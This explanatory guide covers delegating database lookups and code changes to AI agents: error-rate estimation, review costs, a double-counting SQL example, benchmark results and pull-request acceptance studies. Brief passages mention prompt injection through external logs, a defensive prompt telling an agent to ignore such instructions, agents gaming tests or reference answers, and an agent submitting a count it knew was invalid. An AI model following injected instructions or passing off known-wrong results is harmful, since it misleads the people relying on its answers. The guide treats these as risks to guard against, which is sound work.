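The calculation is only as good as the sample. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that the sampled tasks must resemble actual use, because two people with the same software can run into its faults at very different rates. He distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they cause trouble. A developer who tries to trip up the agent with awkward questions about gift cards may find useful bugs, but the share of questions it fails doesn't tell the manager how often her ordinary counts will be wrong. (A statistician can correct for this by giving the awkward questions less weight, if she knows how often they come up.)

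Zhao illustrates the difference with an older study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults in the study would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

The person checking must also be able to recognize errors. If the analyst catches only 80% of wrong counts, finding none in a sample of 60 gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3 / (60 × 0.8), or about 6%, instead of 5%. If she checks only whether each number seems plausible, she may catch so few errors that the sample is almost useless for estimating the error rate.

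Results that share a cause count for less than their number suggests. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations, and the same goes for 60 runs of a single saved query. If the query omits a payment provider, all 60 are wrong together. Nor does a clean overall sample clear every type of task within it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of evidence on drug safety, applies the 3/n rule to subgroups such as age groups, each with its own n. If only ten of the analyst's 60 checks involved refunds, the agent could still be getting about a quarter of refund questions wrong. (With so few cases the exact formula gives 26%, and 3/n gives a slightly high 30%.)

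### When to sample again

An estimate of p applies to a particular agent and a particular kind of work. The retailer should take a new sample when its vendor replaces the model, when the data changes (say, because the shop adds a payment provider) or when people start asking a different kind of question. A change to the agent's instructions or tools can matter as much as a new model. After such a change, it makes sense to check every result for a while and then check fewer. Occasional checks alone would take too long to reveal a problem, because if the analyst checks one weekly count in twenty, she needs 23 years to collect a sample of 60.

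*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends recording error rates, review times and errors that reviewers missed, then using these records to move tasks to a higher or lower level of autonomy. It also recommends making moves to a lower level routine and free of embarrassment, because organisations under pressure to be productive tend only to increase what they delegate.

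### Where averages mislead

Teams usually know d even less well than p, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers miss. A team can estimate d by planting known errors in some results and counting how many the reviewers find. The exact value often doesn't matter. In the code-change example, review is worthwhile as long as it catches more than about 26% of errors. In the live repair, however, the decision depends on whether the engineer catches 80% of wrong repairs or 97%.

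Difficulty can also raise p and lower d at the same time. Suppose half of the code changes are easy, with a 2% chance of error and reviewers who catch 90% of the errors. The other half are hard, with a 38% chance of error and reviewers who catch 30%. Errors then get through in 13.4% of all changes. Calculating from the simple averages, a 20% chance of error and a 60% catch rate, would give only 8%, because it ignores that most of the errors are in the hard changes, where reviewers catch the smallest share. A team whose changes vary like this should work out the costs for easy and hard changes separately.

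The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. Lonkar points out that a reviewer may "correct" a result that was already right, and suggests recording these cases separately from the errors that reviewers fix or miss. Where this happens often, checking costs more than V.

Very large, very rare losses are a more serious problem. Suppose an action has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the retailer's payment records, a loss equal to a million minutes, or about ten years of one person's work. The formula adds only ten minutes to the average loss, so the action may look worthwhile. But the company can't spread the loss over 100,000 attempts if the first bad one puts it out of business. It would also need about 300,000 runs without such a loss to show that the risk was that small.

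For actions like this, a company needs a hard limit that doesn't depend on the agent's average performance. For example, the agent may never delete payment records without a person's approval, however good its track record. Lonkar argues for the same principle in financial documents, where a high overall score must not compensate for errors in critical fields such as amounts and account numbers. Chatrath and colleagues' method can require a cap on severe losses as well as a reliability target. In a simple version that PostHog uses daily, the agent that approves pull requests sends a human any change that contains a word from a fixed list. Such a limit works only if the agent's permissions prevent it from getting around the limit.

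### Are tasks that are easy to check also the ones AI does well?

If so, tasks that are easy to check would also tend to have low error rates, and sorting tasks would be easier. Wei argues for this under the name "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His argument is based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when people agree on what a good solution is and the checker can score many attempts quickly and accurately, ideally with scores that show which of two imperfect solutions is better. The model then gets a huge number of useful corrections.

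The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that what matters is how far an AI can "practice" a task. Practice requires an environment where the AI can start over, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones. Fixing a bug in a copy of the refund code meets these conditions if there are good tests. A real outage doesn't, because nobody can put the customers and the half-written records back as they were for another attempt. Engineers can simulate outages, but the value of that practice depends a good deal on how realistic the simulation is.

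As evidence, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how well AI does at tasks that are hard to check, so we can't test his law by comparing them with tasks that are easy to check. The mechanism he describes is still plausible.

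A common objection is that people overestimate how much they can verify. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* welcomes Karpathy's focus on verifiability but warns that verification might be harder than training the models. It gives the example of Tim Bray, who read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some big errors and many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. Some of the sources cited in the biography didn't support the text.

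Alperen Keles, who has written about verification in programming, objects that a machine can check only what a person has chosen to state. He asks whether two people would write the same tests for the same system. If they wouldn't, whether a task is verifiable depends on the chosen tests as well as the task itself. The refund bug, for example, is easy to verify only if the developer has thought of partly returned orders and written a test for them. A developer who hasn't may wrongly think the task is easy to verify.

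This matters for the cost model because training on a check can lower p and d together. A model that has learned to pass tests makes fewer errors of the kind that tests catch, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be of the kind they miss. Suppose a new model reduces the error rate for code changes from 20% to 10%, but the team's checks now catch only 20% of the errors instead of 70%. The share of changes that reach customers with an error then rises from 6% to 8%, while the share in which the team finds an error falls from 14% to 2%. A team that tracks only the errors it finds would wrongly conclude that the agent has become seven times as reliable.

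## Structured lookups: queries, searches and extraction

Structured lookups are the usual candidates for full delegation because the question is precise, the answer has a fixed form, and a wrong answer leaves the data unchanged. There is often a second way to reach the same answer, which makes it easy to check.

| Kind of lookup | Example at the online retailer | A second way to the answer |
|---|---|---|
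| Database question | How many payments failed last week? | The payment provider's statement |
| Log search | Which errors did the checkout page produce yesterday? | The web server's count of failed requests |
| Code search | Which files call the old refund function? | Deleting the function in a scratch copy and seeing what breaks |
| Extraction | What are the supplier, date and total on each of these 300 invoices? | The line items, which should add up to the total |

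But the second route only helps if somebody takes it, and a lookup can fail without any sign that it needs checking.

### What an output schema guarantees

An output schema is a machine-readable description of the form an answer must take. For the invoices, it might require a supplier (text), a date and a total (a number), and forbid any other field.

Software can enforce a schema after the model has answered or while it is answering. To enforce it afterwards, a program checks the finished answer against the schema and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. Enforcing it during the answer is called constrained decoding. A language model generates text in small pieces, called tokens, by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token the schema doesn't allow to zero. In the field for the invoice total,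 for instance, the model can pick a digit but not a letter. The result always fits the schema unless the model hits a length limit before it finishes.

Enforcing a schema guarantees the right fields and types but not the right values. A narrower schema can rule out some mistakes, such as currencies the retailer doesn't use. A schema can also cause errors. If the total is a required number and the scan is illegible, the model can only produce a valid answer by making a number up.

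*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on data tasks at a simulated food delivery company, some of which involved publishing a table for a dashboard. Of the tables that passed an automatic check of their structure, 66.9% scored zero on their values. These tasks were harder than a typical lookup and some of the models were weak, so the figure is of little use for estimating errors in simple counts. It does show that most tables that pass a structural check can still have wrong values.

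### A query that counts some orders twice

Suppose the retailer's manager asks for revenue by customer last month, which was September. The company keeps orders in one table and payments in another. The agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT o.customer, SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.date >= '2026-09-01' AND o.date < '2026-10-01'
  AND p.status = 'succeeded'
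GROUP BY o.customer;
```

A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, in this case the order number. The agent has a good reason to join the payments, because it wants to leave out orders that nobody paid for. But a customer who splits an order between a gift card and a credit card makes two payments. The join then produces two rows for that order, each with the full order total:

| Order | Customer | Order total | Payment |
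|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Adams | €50 | €20, gift card |
| 101 | Adams | €50 | €30, credit card |
| 102 | Adams | €40 | €40, credit card |
| 103 | Baker | €80 | €30, gift card |
| 103 | Baker | €80 | €50, credit card |
| 104 | Chen | €60 | €60, credit card |

The query adds up the third column, so it counts orders 101 and 103 twice.

| Customer | Agent's answer | Correct revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | €140 | €90 |
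| Baker | €160 | €80 |
| Chen | €60 | €60 |
| **All customers** | **€360** | **€230** |

The query runs without an error and returns the right columns, and every figure looks plausible. The ranking is also wrong, because it shows Baker as a better customer than Adams.

Two quick checks expose the error. The first is to count the rows, which also helps identify the cause. The joined table has six rows but only four different orders, and a sum of order totals needs exactly one row per order. The second is to reconcile the total with a figure from another source. If the finance team has recorded €230 for September, €360 can't be right, though this check doesn't show why.

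The agent can fix the query by testing whether each order has a successful payment instead of attaching every payment to it. Adding up only the distinct order totals also gives the right answer for these four orders, but it would fail if Adams placed two orders for €50, because the query would count only one of them.

People who write database queries for a living make similar mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited the reference answers used to grade AI systems. In one set of 121 queries, four had inflated row counts because of a join or a similar operation. Another four cut off a date range at the start of its last day. In the September example, that mistake would drop nearly all orders from the 30th. The remaining orders would still have one row each, so only the reconciliation would catch it.

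Neither check is complete. If the query credited some of Adams's orders to Chen, both the row count and the total would be correct.

### How agents score on database questions

Text-to-SQL means translating questions in ordinary language into SQL, a language for querying databases. Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually run the model's query and compare the result with that of a reference query.

BIRD, one of the two best-known text-to-SQL benchmarks, has more than 12,000 questions with reference queries over 95 databases. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports a score of 93% for data engineers and database students. Tomitsuka and colleagues report a top AI score of 82.4% on 24 September 2026. General-purpose models do worse than specialised systems. In Google's June figures, reported in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks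 by a wide margin*, Google's specialised system scored 80%, GPT-5.5 about 73% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 71%.

The other is XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which uses databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. On its most popular version, Spider 2.0-Snow, the best score has risen from 23.8% at release to 96.7%. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. XLANG Lab lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 26% in a plain agent and at 61% in one from the Chinese company Meituan.

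These scores measure agreement with reference answers that are often wrong, so they don't establish that lookups are nearly a solved problem. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, so the reference result wasn't wrong in every case. The most common cause was that the person writing the query had misunderstood the data.

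They then corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. One agent's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Another's fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had earned points for repeating the human annotators' mistakes. The Spider team has updated its reference queries since the version that Jin and Zhu audited, so the error rate they found may not apply to the 96.7%. Even so, the retailer shouldn't expect agents to match either leaderboard's accuracy on its own data.

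Newer benchmarks have harder questions and messier data. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then wrote 104 questions that reproduce the problems the companies described. Each question requires combining several databases, and the same book's ID may be "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly on a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. Even with five attempts per question, the best agent got at least one right answer on only 70% of the questions.

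When the agents answered wrongly, they had usually found the right data. A language model sorted the failures and attributed 57% to faulty execution, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to the wrong data source. (These shares are rough, because a human reviewer fully agreed with the model on only two thirds of a sample.)

Results for the newest models are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the models that Tomitsuka and colleagues tested, but it solved only 34.8% of the tasks. Most of the tasks required a forecast or a decision, such as which accounts to ban for fraud. It averaged 90 out of 100 on the finance tasks, which are closer to lookups. But the simulated company had none of the outdated tables and conflicting figures that are common in real companies.

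Questions that sound easy can also be hard. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about a generated company's records. Average accuracy was 6.2% on superlatives and 11.1% on rankings, and finding the longest recorded sales call was among the hardest questions for every model. This may be because an agent has to retrieve every call to find the longest, while the first page of results already contains a plausible answer. The question set is small, so the percentages could easily be quite different on another set.

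Most wrong queries still run without an error message. In a test in *AskWise* (2026), one model wrote 183 queries that matched no reference answer, and 177 of them ran normally. Some of these were probably harmless, since the most common difference in a sample was in which columns the query returned. Wrong joins and wrong sums were the next most common.

Giving the agent better information about the database mainly removes the errors that are easy to notice. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) estimates that supplying the model with the current list of tables and columns eliminated 98.7% of the errors in which it made up or confused them. Only 13 queries still failed to run, but 174 ran and returned the wrong result.

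### Logs, code and documents

In *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), the database company Supabase describes a tool that lets a coding agent run read-only queries on logs, the running records of what a program has done, covering up to 24 hours at a time. On a schedule, the agent compares each hour's errors with those of the hour before and reports new or worse problems, as well as any check it couldn't run. It reports nothing if all is well, so a healthy system may look the same as a schedule that has stopped running. A short daily message that the check has finished would distinguish the two. Eubank and colleagues give no figures for how many problems the agent finds or misses.

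An empty result from a log search is also weak evidence. Programs record only the events their developers chose to record, so a search for failed refunds may find nothing because nobody wrote code to log them.

Code search has a similar weakness. If the agent lists 14 files that call the old refund function, a developer can confirm each one in a minute or two, but can't tell from the list whether the agent missed a fifteenth. A text search can miss calls where the program assembles the function's name while it runs, and it can't find an assumption that has no name, like the one behind PostHog's feature flags. In languages where a compiler checks every reference before the program starts, a developer can delete the function in a scratch copy, and the compiler will list the places that still need it. In other languages, the developer can make the function log every call, then check the log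 after a few weeks. None of the benchmarks above measures code search, so the case for delegating it depends on these checks.

Extraction means copying particular facts from documents into fixed fields. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested nearly always used regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. In a set of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched the end of "FEMALE", so the agent recorded the wrong sex. Both are permitted values, so no schema would catch the mistake. In a set of patents, dates took forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent answered any question correctly.

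*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that agents averaged 34.1% accuracy on questions about a large archive of documents spanning a century, and that none scored above 50%. Answering these questions is harder than reading 300 invoices, because the agent must first find the right document and may then have to calculate something from it.

For extraction, the agent can return each value with its page number and the exact wording it came from. A program can confirm that the wording appears in the document, and a person can check in seconds whether it supports the value. The person's check is needed because an agent asked for an invoice's total could quote the subtotal instead, and the program would still find that wording in the document.

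### Data agents inside companies

Several large companies already rely on agents for database questions. Ma and colleagues cite Uber's QueryGPT, which handles more than 1.2 million queries a month. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) gives the most detailed first-hand account of such an agent. OpenAI's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. Two engineers built the agent in three months, and thousands of employees now use it every day, according to VentureBeat.

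At that size, simply finding the right table takes a lot of time. One employee complained that many tables were nearly alike, except that some included logged-out users and some didn't. The agent therefore draws on six kinds of context:

- how people have used and combined the tables in past queries
- descriptions of tables and columns by experts
- the code that produces each table
- company documents and chat messages
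- corrections saved from earlier conversations
- live queries, when the other information is missing or out of date

The company documents helped when an employee asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent answered that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount. Even a correct query on the usage table alone would have shown a false decline.

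OpenAI tests the agent on a set of important questions, each paired with a human-written query. An automatic grader compares both the agent's query and its result with the expected ones. The tests run continuously, so the team notices when a change makes the agent fail questions it used to answer correctly.

Xu and colleagues don't say how often the agent passes these tests, so their account is evidence of heavy use but not of accuracy. They warn that joins between tables with several matching rows can "silently invalidate results", as happened in the revenue example.

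If a question is unclear and the user doesn't reply to a request for clarification, the agent picks a default, which is risky when nobody reviews the answer. For example, if a manager asks about business growth without giving a date range, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions with the answer, but if the manager pastes only the number into a report, the report's readers won't see them.

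ByteByteGo's later interview, *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, describes the agent's design as deliberately simple and credits its success to the well-organised data underneath. *SynthCorp* (2026) independently found that giving models a single relevant document substantially improved their accuracy on database questions. For the retailer, a page explaining its tables may be a better investment than a more complicated agent.

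### A procedure for delegating a lookup

Five measures make it safer to use an agent's answers without checking each one.

1. **Give the agent read-only credentials.** Its database account should be unable to change anything, and it should see only the data that the person asking may see. OpenAI's agent works this way, so an employee can't use it to get at tables that are otherwise off limits.

2. **Agree on definitions.** The retailer might decide that revenue means the totals of paid orders, without tax and before refunds, and that a month follows the shop's time zone. Some companies build such definitions into a semantic layer, software that turns "revenue" into the same calculation every time. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) points out that better prompts only make the right column more likely, and that the model can still generate a wrong one.

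3. **Show the query with the answer.** The agent should also give the date range, its assumptions and the number of rows before and after each join. An analyst can't see the double counting in a total of €360, but the jump from four rows to six gives it away.

4. **Reconcile the result with a known total.** The total must come from a source that doesn't share the likely fault. Running the same query twice proves nothing, and a second agent may make the same mistake with the same table.

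5. **Let the agent answer "not found".** The schema should accept an empty value with a reason, and the instructions should say that this is an acceptable answer.

The fourth measure separated the successful runs from the failing ones in one of the tasks set by Tomitsuka and colleagues, which depended on who was a member of a discount programme on a given day. Members whose card was declined lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed on file for weeks. Twenty-four failing runs determined membership from the contract dates. The three successful runs worked it out from the billing history and checked the result against orders that had received a member benefit. One of them had also begun with the contract dates, but started over after finding that 1,057 orders from supposed members had received no benefit.

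Another of their tasks shows why the fifth measure matters. The agent had to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent each month. The phones reported every half hour while couriers were idle, but the database kept only hourly records. In 46 of 47 runs, the agent got all 12 months wrong. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the phones had sent, but it still submitted the count.

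An agent that is allowed to answer "not found" may search badly and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes queries that ran normally but returned only zeros or empty results, often because the model didn't know what values the data contained. For example, an agent that looks for payments marked "failed" in a table that marks them "declined" will report that no payments failed. Before it reports zero, the agent should list the values in the column it searched.

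A program can do most of the checking for a recurring lookup. For example, it can run the saved query each week, compare the total with the payment provider's statement and alert an analyst only if they differ by more than 0.5%.

### When a person should review the answer

A person should step in when a term in the question is ambiguous, usually before the agent starts. For example, "Who are our best customers?" could be asking about revenue, profit or number of orders. Such ambiguity is common enough that *BIRD-INTERACT* tests agents on conversations instead of single questions, on the grounds that most real database work involves some back and forth.

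Review also makes sense when an important decision depends on the answer. In the cost model's example, checking a count for an internal report was worthwhile only if the agent was wrong more than 25% of the time. The best BIRD system disagrees with the reference answers on about 18% of questions, so a count with that error rate would not need checking, but one with GPT-5.5's 43% error rate on questions across several messy databases would. If the retailer uses the revenue list to decide which customers lose their discount, somebody should read the query first, even if the agent is much more accurate than both of these systems.

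Sensitive data also needs review because even a correct answer can do harm. The average salary of a department with one employee is that employee's salary, and nobody can take the number back once it is in a shared report. The reviewer should check who will receive the answer as well as whether it is right. Documents and logs from outside the company can also contain instructions aimed at the agent. Supabase uses prompts to tell the agent to ignore these instructions, but the agent may still follow them.

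Finally, a person should review the query when there is no second source for the answer, which is typical when the company has never counted something before. Sometimes the analyst can partly check the query by running it on an earlier month that the finance team has already closed. If the August total matches, she still has to check whether anything changed in September. For example, a new option to split payments, introduced in September, would make a query that was right in August count some September orders twice.

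## Code changes: what to hand over and how to review it

A code change lasts longer than the answer to a lookup. A manager reads last week's count of failed payments once, but refund code runs on every refund until somebody replaces it, and other developers build on it in the meantime. Supervised collaboration is therefore the usual choice for code, and the amount of review needed depends on the kind of change.

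| Kind of change | Example at the online retailer | How to check it | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Setup instructions for the refund service | Follow the instructions | Nothing breaks when a page is wrong |
| Tests | A test for partly returned orders | Run it on the code before and after the fix | The test may pass whatever the code does |
| Dependency update | A newer version of the library that prints invoices | Run the existing tests | Changed behaviour that no test covers |
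| Mechanical refactoring | Renaming a function in 40 files | Compile the code and run the tests | References the compiler can't see |
| Bug fix | Gift-card refunds that are too high | Reproduce the bug, then try again | Related cases that are still wrong |
| Feature | Refunds as store credit | Use it, and ask whoever wanted it | Wishes that nobody wrote down |
| Performance | A faster checkout page | Measure the speed before and after | A gain that disappears under real traffic |
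| Security | Rules for who may issue refunds | Have a specialist read it and try to break in | A single route that nobody tried |
| Architecture | Moving payments into a separate service | Discuss it beforehand | Problems that appear months later |

Teams can delegate internal documentation and mechanical refactoring most fully, because documentation mistakes do little harm and a compiler does most of the checking for refactoring. For security and architecture, a person should make the main decisions before the agent writes anything. Architectural mistakes are hard to undo once other code depends on them. Other code changes need a reviewer, and a vague feature is harder to review than a fix for an easily reproducible bug.

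### Acceptance by kind of change

Most evidence about how these kinds of changes turn out comes from GitHub, where many pull requests by agents are public. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 of them, made by five agents in 116,211 repositories (each holds a project's code and its history). A smaller set of 33,596 comes from repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and includes comments and reviews.

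*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed this whole smaller set and found that projects had merged 71% of the requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only 7,156 closed requests, each with a comment or review from somebody other than its creator. Projects had merged 69% of these.

| Kind of change | Merged, all 33,596 requests | Merged, 7,156 requests with feedback |
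|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 82% |
| Automated checks and release pipelines | 79% | 75% |
| Tests | 79%* | 62% |
| Build system and dependencies | 74% | 73% |
| Features | 71%* | 66% |
| Refactoring | 70%* | 71% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 69%* | 84% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 66% |
| Performance | 55% | 55% |

*Calculated from the rates and counts that Ehsani and colleagues give for each agent.

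Documentation is near the top of both columns and performance is at the bottom. This fits the idea that agents do better at well-structured work, but Pinna and colleagues point out that projects may review documentation less strictly.

The average merge rate for tests is misleading because Codex submitted 86% of the test changes in the larger set. Projects merged 84% of Codex's test changes, but only 50% of Devin's and 37% of Copilot's. Among the requests with feedback, Codex's rate for tests was 60%, so projects presumably merged many of its other tests without comment. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) likewise warns that in an expanded version of the dataset, where Codex accounts for half of the 71,677 requests, a pattern across all agents can contradict the pattern within each one.

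Merge rates for bug fixes seem to vary more between agents than merge rates vary between documentation and performance changes. In the set with feedback, projects merged 83% of Codex's fixes, 80% of Cursor's and 46% of Devin's. But people use these agents in different projects and in different ways, and the rankings aren't stable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than those of Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest merge rates in the last quarter studied.

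The kind of change affected acceptance more in Android projects than in iOS projects. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) reports that Android projects accepted every translation change and 75% of bug fixes, but a smaller share of features and refactorings. In iOS projects, acceptance rates hardly differed between kinds of change.

All the requests in the table date from July 2025 or earlier, so today's models wrote none of them. The percentages are probably out of date, but the ranking of the kinds of change may still hold, since it depends partly on how easily a reviewer can check the work.

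### Why projects reject agents' changes

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests to find out why requests fail. They classified 562 by main reason and excluded the other 38, which had been deleted or archived.

| Reason | Requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 | 41% |
| Another request already did the same work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 | 18% |
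| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 | 3% |
| Only setup or trial changes | 13 | 2% |
| Agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 | 2% |
| Misunderstood task, wrong branch or licence problem | 13 | 2% |

Reviewers gave incorrect or incomplete code as the reason in only 34 cases. The code in the other cases may also have been wrong, since nobody had seriously examined the largest group.

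In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the agent's failures from other causes of rejection. Of 353 rejected requests, 36% had clearly failed on technical grounds, 31% were rejected for other reasons, such as a duplicate request or an inactive project, and 33% had no visible reason. Agents were at fault in 53% of the rejections that had a visible reason, so the rejection rate overstates how often agents write bad code, though bad code still accounts for many rejections.

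Reviewers can also reject a bug fix because nobody needs it yet. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists low priority as a reason for rejection, along with wrong approaches, failed tests and sessions in which the agent produced no code. A developer at the retailer could avoid many low-priority rejections by searching the open pull requests and asking the code's owner whether the change is wanted before starting the agent.

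### Why an accepted change can still be wrong

An accepted request shows that somebody with permission merged it, but not how carefully they reviewed it. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged requests and found no visible feedback or correction by a reviewer in 79% of them. Among Codex's requests, 165 of 167 had none. Some reviewers will have read the code and found nothing to change, but the record doesn't show which ones did and which merged it without reading.

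Researchers can test performance work more directly, by measuring whether the code got faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for 30 merged fixes by agents. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Many of the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they would not have exposed the failures.

The same study partly explains why projects merged 41% of agents' requests but 80% of people's. Once a reviewer had approved a request, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without approval, they were 12% and 61%. People often merge their own changes, and the share of requests merged by somebody other than the author was about the same for both groups. People's higher acceptance rate can therefore reflect permission to merge more than better code.

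Another approach is to check what happens after the merge. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days. Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of human merges needed such a repair, a difference of about one repair per 75 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

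*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and measured how often projects reverted them, meaning they took the change out again. Projects reverted Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three agents did not differ detectably from the human rate.

Researchers also disagree about how long agents' code lasts before somebody changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count each line or each pull request. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in most comparisons across repositories when the analysis treated every line as independent. That finding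 largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

None of these measures counts errors that nobody has noticed. Survival is a particularly poor measure of correctness, because code can also last when developers find it too confusing to change. Together, the studies suggest that agents' merged code needs somewhat more early repair than human code and is not clearly worse afterwards. A project that merges an agent's work without reading it can't assume the same results, because many of the changes in these studies had passed some human review.

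### How success falls with the length of the task

Longer changes give an agent more chances to go wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a repository, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. If a merge with two commits had a 4% chance of needing a repair, one with 20 commits would have a chance of about 20%. Difficulty may explain part of this link, since a developer who struggles with a change tends to make more commits.

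METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the decline in terms of time horizons. It gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter.

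Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. On the curve, shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Going from ten hours to two, a fivefold cut, raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Another fivefold cut, to 24 minutes, raises them to 16:1.

| Time a person would need | Odds of success | Chance of success |
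|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98% |

A model that completes day-long tasks half the time may still fail one in seventeen half-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore the wrong measure for unchecked work, and even the 80% horizon is too long for most purposes.

A horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended, because an agent may take minutes on a task that would take a person hours. It doesn't carry over directly to a company's own code either, because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a way to score the result, while the refund bug involves old orders, undocumented habits and a developer who may not have thought of every case.

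Splitting a long task helps because somebody can check each piece before the agent builds on it. Without those checks, splitting doesn't improve the odds. If a ten-hour task consists of 25 pieces of 24 minutes each, and the agent has a 94% chance of getting each piece right, it gets all 25 right only about 21% of the time.

Large changes can still be good candidates for delegation when the team can check the new code against the old program. After a port to another programming language, for example, the team can run both versions on the same input and compare the output, much as PostHog did with its query interpreter. A new feature of the same size has no old version to compare it with, so someone has to judge whether each part does what the company wants.

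### Supervising a change from start to finish

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects, and divided the work into seven stages. The developer plans the task, monitors the agent or waits while it works, and then reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer either instructs the agent again (which the researchers call teaching) or fixes it by hand, then reviews the result again. Finally, the developer may update assets, such as instruction files and tests, so the problem doesn't come back.

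They then used these stages to analyse 102 discussions among developers on Reddit. The resulting advice describes what developers do and recommend. Much of this advice fits the evidence from pull requests, but nobody has yet tested whether, for example, more planning leads to fewer errors.

Supervision starts with acceptance criteria, the conditions a change must meet before anyone merges it. A developer who writes them after seeing the code may unconsciously fit them to what the agent has built. For the refund bug, they could look like this:

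- For a €50 order paid with a €20 gift card and €30 by credit card, a full refund returns €20 to the gift card and €30 to the credit card.
- If €10 has already gone back to the credit card, refunding the rest returns €20 to each.
- The new tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code.
- All existing refund tests still pass, and nobody has edited them.
- Only the refund calculation and its tests have changed.

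The last condition is a limit on what the agent may change. Some of the developers Park and colleagues studied set this limit by naming the files an agent could edit and listing what it must leave alone.

Next, the developer asks the agent for a plan and corrects it before the agent writes any code. A developer can read in a minute that the agent intends to recalculate refunds from the order total, and reply that it should use the payments instead. Finding the same misunderstanding in 300 lines of code takes much longer. Some developers have the agent ask them about missing details, or have a second model criticise the plan, though they still have to decide which criticisms are right.

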